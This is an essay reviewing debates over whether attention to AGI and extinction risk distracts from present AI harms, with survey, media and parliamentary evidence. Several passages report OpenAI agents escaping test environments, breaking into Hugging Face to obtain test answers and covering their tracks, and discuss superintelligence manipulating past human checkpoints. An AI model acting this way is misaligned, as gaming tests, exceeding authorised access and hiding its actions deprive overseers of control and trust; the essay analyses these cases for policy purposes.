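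Richards and colleagues object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability of it above zero outweighs every other harm. The objection works against anyone who treats extinction this way, but a regulator can choose to count only the people now alive, which makes the harm finite. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which many ordinary dangers exceed. At Hubinger's 10 per cent, the figure is 800 million. The comparison with present harms therefore depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

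Price answers a related objection by saying that the probabilities experts give for AI are "very far from tiny". His answer depends heavily on the experts' judgment, and he concedes that major figures disagree. If Ball is right that people in the industry make poor forecasters, their estimates are less reliable than Price assumes. That doesn't justify a figure near zero, though, because poor forecasters can err in either direction.

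Price's rule shows that nobody should ignore the risk, but a regulator can't use it alone to decide how much of a budget the risk deserves. That also depends on what an extra inspector can achieve. An inspector who audits hiring software might prevent a known kind of discrimination within the year, while one who studies loss of control might prevent something far worse or achieve nothing. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile, so they disagree with Price less than the two titles suggest.

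They also have a better argument for waiting than the one about Pascal. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so killing them would shut it down too unless machines had already automated the whole economy. Automating the economy would take many steps, and each would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene. On this view, regulators can attend to present harms now and turn to the risk of extinction when the warning signs appear.

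Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on the later checkpoints, because a superintelligent system might manipulate its way past them. The safest time to intervene is before anyone builds one. Waiting for warning signs also requires somebody to look for them, and OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments before they reached Hugging Face.

### Whether AGI risk is merely speculative

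In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi (2025) bases his case on the idea that a risk with no observed cases is easier to postpone. He divides AI risks into an "observable" level, which includes lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power, and a "speculative" level, which consists of misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He lists the current impact of both speculative risks as "none observed". He concludes that attention to speculative risks takes policy effort and funding away from observable ones.

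El Louadi's main evidence is historical. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which would design a better one still. El Louadi writes that sixty years later, nobody had seen a system improve itself in a sustained way without human direction, and people had devised every major advance of 2023 to 2025. He adds that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

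The test scores prove little, because no model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU and yearly gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. His two levels are also less distinct than they appear. Under the impact of lost jobs, he lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast, and he wants to keep forecasts out of the observable column.

Events in 2026 made some of El Louadi's claims out of date within a year. METR's measurements at Anthropic show that AI now speeds up the research that produces its successors, so his claim that self-improvement has no current effect is no longer true. Phillips recounts that OpenAI's agents also worked together and tried to cover their tracks during the Hugging Face break-in. El Louadi could reply that he had always counted difficulties with alignment as observable problems that engineers can solve. But then the same behaviour would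 count as speculative only when the damage is large, and a regulator who studies the small cases also learns about the large ones.

He also argued that nobody can design rules for a machine that does not exist yet, but some of that work has turned out to be possible. Researchers can rerun a break-in under controlled conditions and count how often a model repeats it, as Anthropic did, and a law can require companies to run such tests before each release.

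Other parts of his case still stand. METR measured research that people did faster with AI's help, which is far from an AI redesigning itself without people. No system has permanently escaped human control. It still takes several steps of argument to get from a hacked company to human extinction, and Marcus's complaint that nobody has supplied the last steps applies as much after the break-ins as before. Loss of control is no longer speculative as a kind of behaviour, but extinction is, and critics who say "AGI risk is speculative" rarely make clear which of the two they mean.

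### Remedies that serve both concerns, and remedies that compete

Some regulatory measures address both present harms and the risks of AGI. Tokson and colleagues' main example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They can find toxic answers, but they can also learn how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Tokson and colleagues also favour government screening before deployment and liability for the harm that products cause. They add that once a first set of rules exists, lawmakers can amend it for new dangers without starting again.

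| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against AGI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Finds biased, false or toxic answers | Finds dangerous knowledge and attempts to leave a test |
| Incident reports | Alert regulators to leaks and injuries | Give early evidence of lost control |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Makes developers more careful, but only while someone is left to sue |
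| Public disclosure of training data and design | Helps outsiders trace bias and errors | Could help others copy a dangerous model |
| Limits on publishing model parameters | Little direct use, and may protect large companies from competitors | Keep people from stripping out safeguards |
| Pause in training | Leaves today's products on sale | Delays more capable models |

Even in testing, work on present harms and work on AGI risks overlap only partly. A tester looking for bias might compare a model's answers about men and women, while one looking for loss of control might put the model in a computer network and check whether it stays inside. The same law can require both tests, and the same access to the model makes both possible, but each test takes different skills and its own time.

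The value of incident reports depends on how the law defines an incident. California's definition in SB 53 leaves out leaks like the 2023 ChatGPT leak and can leave out break-ins that hurt nobody. Campaigners against present harms and people who fear extinction both have reason to want a wider definition, and they could ask for it together.

The conflict is sharpest over openness. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on publishing models make sense for someone who wants to prevent an autonomous AI beyond human control, but warn that such limits could hinder transparency and action against monopolies. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose how they build their models, while people who fear that criminals will copy a dangerous model want those details kept secret. A regulator with powers like the European Commission's can reduce this conflict by reading the documents in confidence,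 but that would not help outside researchers who want to check a company's claims.

Richards and colleagues think that prioritizing extinction risk can weaken work on known risks, but not the reverse. The dispute over openness suggests otherwise, because a rule that forced every developer to publish its models would help people who study bias but make it impossible to withdraw a dangerous model. Even so, Brauner and Chan, who take extinction risk seriously, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

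Present harms and extinction risk can require different measures. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument, but concede that removing bias and abuse from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms and do nothing to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire on which every researcher must explain how a project might contribute to human extinction. Someone who builds software to sort job applications would truthfully report no such danger and never have to say whether the software treats women fairly.

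The Sanders and Casar bill could distract from present harms or help address them. Its ban on superintelligence would not help someone a chatbot has defamed. But its pause on advanced research would last until a new safety regime existed, and Congress would decide what that regime covers. If the regime required tests for bias and fabricated statements as well as for loss of control, a bill motivated by fear of AGI would make companies deal with present harms before they could resume that research.

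## Evidence on whether AGI takes attention from present harms

If the distraction argument is right, people who hear more about AGI and extinction should worry less about the harms AI already causes, or do less about them. The most careful test so far, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), examined worry in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

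### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with the opening lines of their articles. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

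Hoes and Gilardi ran the studies in February, May and June 2024 and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They measured 19 outcomes, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI. They based their conclusion about distraction on three ratings: how capable AI is of causing a given harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. In the first study they asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second study and about all three in the last.

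The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses at once (they had registered 69 in advance). Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
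|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
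| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had evidently read them. The only significant change in ratings of immediate harms was an increase. In all four groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

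One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value was just above the usual significance threshold. The effect did not reappear in the last study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from each category. Half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the last was American, so a difference between the countries may also partly explain why the results differed.

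The null result is informative because the study could have detected an effect. The p-values before adjustment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way in the last study. Five headlines about extinction are therefore unlikely to have lowered any of Americans' three ten-point ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and lost jobs, by more than about 0.2 points.

The effect of months of such headlines is harder to judge. The comparison with a control group also makes existential headlines look less distracting than they would be in practice. People in the control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction has to leave out another story, perhaps one about a biased hiring program. The group that read about immediate harms would be a better comparison for measuring the effect of replacing one story with the other.

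Describing the result in a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that people can discuss distant dangers without automatically becoming less alert to current ones. The paper's title is blunter, and some readers have gone further. Hoes tested one version of the distraction claim, about the opinions of individuals, but the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that she checked the claim and that it "simply is not true".

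Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. This makes it less likely that talk of AGI has drawn the public's attention away from present harms. It also casts some doubt on Tokson and colleagues' hope that fear of catastrophe will win support for AI rules in general.

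### Concern and institutional attention

Budgets limit institutional attention but not individual concern. A survey respondent can rate their concern about bias and extinction at nine out of ten each, but an agency with twelve inspectors cannot assign all twelve to both.

Public concern and institutional attention can also change independently. A minister might move four of a regulator's inspectors to work on loss of control after meeting a worried scientist, and a public survey would not detect the change. Or the public might become far more worried about chatbots while regulators open no cases. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether AGI distracts regulators, which is the most plausible form of the distraction argument. Testing it would require counting what institutions do, such as how they assign staff and which cases they open.

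### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, made an early attempt to assess whether AGI takes attention from present harms. He says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his analysis for their claim that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, though they call the evidence only "suggestive". Grunewald considered each of his five kinds of evidence weak on its own.

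Some of the policy from 2023 suggests that talk of extinction did not take attention from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came out at the end of October, after a spring and summer of such talk, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, one of the critics who worry about distraction, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections, though this is weak evidence because introducing a bill takes little effort. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November suggests the opposite, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. Biden's order is weaker evidence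 now than it was in 2023, because the Trump administration later began dismantling his AI policies as barriers to innovation.

Grunewald then looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. He measured the effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much each topic's search interest normally varies. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, rose by 0.4. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

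Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception to his finding that present harms had lost no attention. His figures contain another, a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. The fall is tiny, and his model assumes that nothing he left out affected several topics at once, which he admits is false. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

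His evidence on social media followers is the weakest. Critics such as Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, and each had a sudden jump around that time. But all three had publicly argued against the extinction warnings, and some of their new followers may have been drawn by that dispute rather than by the problems they work on.

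The funding figures are stronger evidence because a grant pays for actual work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. But these figures cover few recipients and come mostly from two foundations that already supported such work. A foundation can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect choices made before the extinction warnings. Grunewald also did not compare these sums with funders' spending on extinction research, so he could not say whether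 present harms were getting a smaller share of a growing total.

Finally, Grunewald considered environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution. Rich countries brought air pollution under some control before they took up climate change, and air pollution's share of deaths worldwide has fallen over three decades. He conceded that the decline could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction. He also noted that many critics of AI care only about current damage, whereas few environmentalists do.

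He found some reason to think that talk of extinction had not yet reduced attention or resources for present harms, which was a fair reading of about eight months of data. He also came to doubt that the question mattered much, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about. That is true in an ideal debate, but a regulator has to assign its staff before the experts agree.

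### What newspapers, committees and parliaments discuss

Later studies have used much larger samples. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI. They used GPT-4o to categorise the effects. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles, compared with 50.6 per cent for societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9 per cent for legal and rights-related risks, mostly privacy and discrimination.

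If AGI takes 7.2 per cent of coverage, total coverage of AI's harms has to grow by only about 8 per cent for present harms to get as much as before. The growth needed is even smaller if one accounts for articles that cover several risks. The press therefore does not seem to have been obsessed with extinction, at least until late 2024. However, environmental damage, a present harm, got much less coverage than extinction, appearing in only 1.9 per cent of articles.

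GPT-4o was not a very reliable coder. Its overall score against human coders was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had found. The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same three researchers, used a different list that combined environmental and socioeconomic risks, and the combined category ranked first. Both studies pooled almost three years of news, so neither can show whether coverage of present harms fell when talk of extinction rose sharply in 2023.

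Reports from American state governments give more direct evidence of policymakers' concerns. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025, and recorded every risk each one mentioned. Eleven reports raised discrimination or toxic content, and eight raised privacy or security. None mentioned the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals against human ones, which appears in 48 per cent of the research documents used for comparison.

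These reports never discussed AGI, so something else must explain why they largely left out some of the harms that critics of AGI talk care about most. Only three of the 18 committees mentioned the concentration of power, three mentioned environmental damage, and one mentioned people's loss of control over their own decisions. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks (for farming they listed no risks) and that industry was heavily represented among the people they consulted. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and three from civic groups.

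*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that claims about the future had drawn attention away from present harms. Promises of benefits were mainly responsible. Sam Altman said AI tools might one day help cure cancer, and senators repeated such hopes with fewer qualifications than the witnesses had given. Stuart Russell, who also warns about losing control of AI, put the value of successful AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

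If Leach is right, AGI did distract the senators, but mostly because they were hopeful about it. That would count against critics who blame the distraction on people warning about extinction. Her method cannot show how much attention present harms lost, because she grouped passages of testimony into themes without counting how much time each subject got. She was also looking for the industry's influence from the start. The subcommittee gave one of its six hearings to election deepfakes and another to journalism, both present concerns.

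Chueri and Törnberg (2026) made the largest count in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examining 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They first searched for words connected with AI and automation, then used Google's Gemini model to pick out speeches about work. Gemini agreed with the lead human coder on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8 per cent of the speeches compared. The share of speeches that touched on AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent, and the share of those speeches connected with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent.

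Multiplying these figures shows that speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of everything parliamentarians said. All other speeches about AI, which would include those about AGI, grew by only about 30 per cent. So work became a much larger part of the debate during three years in which warnings about AGI were common. But speeches about work were not necessarily about harm. When speakers proposed a response, 55 per cent of proposals were to support or invest in AI and only 22 per cent were to regulate or restrict it. Chueri and Törnberg did not code talk of AGI, so their data can't show whether parliaments that discussed it more said less about workers.

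All these counts end before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and warnings about rogue AI became much more prominent, so an effect that was small in 2024 may not be small now. In those same months, 42 attorneys general were investigating how chatbots treat their users, which is weak evidence that present harms were still getting attention.

### The problem of cause

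After its release in November 2022, ChatGPT drew attention to nearly every AI risk at once, so rising totals cannot show whether talk of AGI was holding back attention to other risks. In Grunewald's data, searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Yet he estimates from his model that interest in existential risk reduced copyright searches. Both can be true if the AI boom raised searches by more than talk of extinction lowered them. The same reasoning applies to the grants and the parliamentary speeches.

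Correlations between attention to AGI and attention to present harms have a similar flaw. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's letter is dated eight days later. A powerful new model gives people reasons to look up both bias and extinction in the same week, so interest in one can appear to increase interest in the other even if it actually reduces it. A critic who cites falling attention to present harms would have the opposite problem, because the fall can also have another cause. The Trump administration's retreat from Biden's policies took attention away from bias, and its stated reason was innovation, so it would be wrong to blame people who warn about AGI for that decline.

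### A study that could separate the two

To isolate the effect of AGI talk, a researcher needs moments when it increased for reasons unrelated to any new product or accident. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 is a reasonable candidate because its organisers chose the date. The researcher could compare parliaments in countries where the press covered the statement heavily with those in countries where the press barely covered it. ChatGPT was available in most countries in both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out.

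Suppose that speeches about discrimination by AI rise from 40 to 60 a month in countries with heavy coverage of AGI and from 40 to 70 in the others. The increase is ten speeches smaller in the first group, so talk of AGI may have prevented ten speeches a month there, even though attention grew in both groups. Researchers should count speeches rather than percentages of the AI debate, because a new topic lowers every other topic's percentage even when people discuss those topics as much as before.

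This method assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Data from the months before the statement would help to check that, but countries where the press writes a lot about AGI may also have bigger AI industries and different politics, so one event would not be enough. There are also few speeches to compare. Chueri and Törnberg's first search found 19,411 possible AI speeches across 33 parliaments and 40 months, or about 15 per parliament per month, and only a few of those would concern discrimination. Even so, coding the same speeches again for AGI and for particular harms would be an easy way to start.

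An experiment with officials would give clearer evidence about cause and effect. A researcher could randomly assign several thousand American state legislators to receive a short briefing on AI and extinction, AI and discrimination, or a subject unrelated to AI. Each legislator would then divide 100 hours of committee time among all the subjects their legislature deals with. Because the total is fixed, giving one subject more time would mean giving others less, a trade-off that Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not have to make. The researcher could also count the bills each legislator introduced over the next year.

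Including subjects other than AI is important because legislators who could divide their hours only among AI risks would have to take any extra hours for extinction from another AI risk. The design itself would then produce the distraction being measured. If legislators could give hours to any subject on their agenda, those who had read about extinction might take the extra hours from farming or transport and leave the hours for discrimination unchanged.

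## Whether talking about AGI promotes it

Talk of AGI might do harm even if it took no time or money away from anything else. According to the legitimation argument, people who discuss AGI make it seem real, inevitable or worth building, whether they praise it or condemn it, so even a campaigner who demands a ban on AGI publicizes it. Some on the left say people who warn of extinction do this, and call it "criti-hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* takes the word from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech.

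Even hostile discussion of AGI could promote it in at least four ways. It could advertise AI's power, make AGI look inevitable, lead people to treat the companies building it as experts, or put an ill-defined term into policy. Critics often make all four claims at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Publicity and inevitability

Anyone who warns that a machine could overthrow humanity implies that it is extremely capable, and a customer may conclude that it can also handle ordinary business tasks. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, part of *Artificial Power* by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The institute claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Companies like to use this vocabulary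 themselves. Meta named its language model division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Euronews (2025) described "superintelligence" as a buzzword that companies like Meta use to hype their models.

But AI Now does not estimate how many sales or how much investment the warnings have brought in, and warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Florida's attorney general cites OpenAI's own statements about extinction in his lawsuit against the company. A company that wanted only publicity could promote its models' abilities without warning that they might kill people.

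*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, develops the claim about inevitability most fully. Since the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks this moving date suits the industry, because it is close enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to postpone accountability. Investors then fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies building it, and governments hold off regulating for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI get less money, so the prediction helps make itself come true.

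AI Now gives an example of how this reasoning can excuse present damage. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, played down the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people are not set up to solve climate change together and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

O'Sullivan's point about the moving date is weaker now that AI speeds up AI research. His account of how predictions attract money is plausible, but it applies better to people who promise AGI than to people who want to stop it. Anyone who asks a government to ban AGI assumes that people can decide not to build it, which isn't true of someone who argues that America has to build it before China does. Official confidence in a technology also doesn't guarantee results. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japanese dominance in AI,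 and AI Now points out that the programme failed to meet even its own goals.

### Company forecasts as expert advice

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year", The National (2025) reported. After a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. More than 70 AI scientists then asked her to retract her claim, according to RTÉ. The scientists dismissed those statements in their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

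This is unusually good evidence because it traces von der Leyen's sentence back to three people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. But she was repeating the companies' forecasts, not a critic's warning. The episode shows that sellers can gain authority from their own talk of AGI, but it is much weaker evidence on whether their opponents' talk of AGI also gives the sellers authority.

Her forecast has also held up better than the scientists expected. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to test, but in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen add that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The scientists were still right to want impartial evidence, because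 in May 2025 the Commission could not have known which of the sellers' claims would prove accurate.

AI Now worries more broadly that if AGI is expected to transform every field, the people who build it will start to look like experts in every field, and nurses or teachers will be seen as people the change happens to. In the institute's example from chemistry, researchers claimed in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for missing systematic errors. The chemists caught a problem that knowledge of AI alone had not revealed. A regulator can guard against such mistakes fairly cheaply by consulting specialists in the field.

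### An ill-defined term in policy

The Commission also mentions AGI in its AI Continent plan, where it expects the next generation of frontier models "to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, treat this passage as company speculation turned into policy, and set it beside the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Ordinary demand for computing could justify building more data centres, so the sentence about AGI may have had little effect on the target. But if it did affect the target, nobody could check later whether the money had bought any progress "towards" AGI, because there is no agreed way to measure that progress.

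Companies have more freedom in how they define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it by $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) collects these examples and concludes that the definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. Alex Hanna is research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute.

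Hanna and Bender think people who take AGI seriously make two mistakes. They assume that a program good at predicting words can also fill gaps in social services or do science by itself, and they treat AGI as a reason to abandon existing social commitments. Altman, for example, has imagined giving everyone a share of computing power, which Hanna and Bender consider an odd answer to people's actual needs.

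They also blame promises of AGI for two American policies, the Stargate data centre project and the House of Representatives' 2025 vote for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The link to Stargate is easy to accept, since the investor Masayoshi Son talked about AGI at the White House event that launched it. They offer no comparable evidence for a link to the moratorium, and its supporters had other reasons, such as not wanting companies to face fifty sets of rules. The Senate later removed the moratorium from the bill.

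### Whether AGI is a meaningful concept

Some critics object to the idea of AGI itself. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in 2025 that AGI is an unscientific myth that distorts the regulation of digital technology. He finds three connected fallacies in predictions that AGI will threaten humanity:

- that a machine can have a "general" intelligence, when machines are built and trained for particular purposes
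- that a machine will have its own goals and desires, including a wish to survive
- that a machine that calculates better than people will gain unlimited power over physical resources and institutions

Mueller's most persuasive point is that even a brilliant program needs electricity, equipment and people willing to act for it, which limits its power. But a program does not need unlimited power to do serious damage, and controlling thousands of computers might be enough.

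He is right about desires, but that doesn't fully support his conclusion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, and they didn't need human-like desires to do it. The danger came from their using an unauthorised method to carry out an assigned task. A regulator can worry about that without believing that software wants to survive.

Generality is the hardest of the three to judge. Mueller is right that no single scale covers everything from a calculator to a god. But one language model can write code, summarise a contract and discuss a rash, so it is clearly more general than a chess program. The word "general" may be more useful for comparing systems than for defining an endpoint.

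*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues, 2025) quotes Mueller's description of AGI as "an emperor with no clothes", but its own argument is that AI researchers should stop using AGI as the goal that guides the whole field. It describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

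| Trap | What goes wrong | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | Developers all pursue "AGI" but define it differently |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague terms make claims hard to refute | Researchers call a model's ability to connect objects with their context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A political choice passes for a technical one | A purely statistical definition of intelligence leaves out why some abilities matter more |
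| Goal lottery | Luck or money selects the goal | Developers chase top benchmark scores that say little about real use |
| Generality debt | "General" replaces a decision about what a tool is for | Engineers cannot test a system under normal conditions if it is meant for every condition |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Only a few companies can afford the computing power to take part |

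The trap of bad science matters most for regulators. If a company announces that its model shows signs of AGI, an official cannot design an experiment to disprove it, because almost any result is compatible with some definition of AGI. An official could test a more specific claim, such as that the model can repair a certain type of program in under an hour.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept, though, that vagueness alone is not enough reason to drop a word. People have never agreed on exactly what privacy or fairness means, and both ideas are useful partly because people keep arguing about them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore have to argue that the idea of AGI does more harm than other contested ideas. They support this with examples and earlier research, but they do not compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that don't, which would be the natural way to test it.

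Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the opposing view that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. One earlier proposal divides progress towards AGI into levels, like the standard levels of automation for cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work might avoid some of the traps, but answer that the word has acquired so much cultural weight that even careful researchers would feed utopian or apocalyptic fantasies by using it. They prefer that different groups choose many specific goals together. If the field insists on one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is kinder than AGI but hardly more specific, and AI companies already profess it.

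The AI Now Institute concentrates on whether anyone would recognise AGI if it arrived. It objects that companies rely on tests such as FrontierMath, which consist of narrow questions with definite answers and cannot show whether a model could cure cancer. The objection is still sensible even though models now get nearly all of those questions right (Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026). A regulator can accept this criticism of the term AGI without accepting the institute's low opinion of AI's abilities. The institute's evidence that AGI is far away has not held up well. The institute relies on a survey published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also endorses the view that AI cannot create anything and only remixes what people have made, which is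 hard to reconcile with models that discover new attacks on encryption.

### Warnings as a business strategy

O'Sullivan suspects that AI executives gain directly from their warnings. By talking about catastrophe, they cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that would justify enormous investment, little regulation and control by a few people. Investors may forgive a company's losses if they think it is building humanity's last invention. He regards Anthropic's emphasis on safety as theatre for the same reason.

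O'Sullivan's main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees who had joined a company that promised to protect humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned and the board members resigned. He infers that a company sets its warnings aside when they conflict with profit.

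Although the episode is good evidence about who controlled OpenAI, it does little to show that the warnings brought in the money, because by then Microsoft was investing in a company with a hugely popular product. Staff may also have backed Altman because they trusted him more than they trusted the board. O'Sullivan concedes that the abstract work on superintelligence had some value, since it clarified questions of control that later policy discussions took up.

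David Sacks voiced a similar suspicion from the opposite political side. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the charge.

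Regulatory capture works through costs that do not depend on a company's size. Suppose each developer has to spend $5 million a year on audits. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. The large company might gladly pay for audits that made nobody safer if they drove the start-up out of business.

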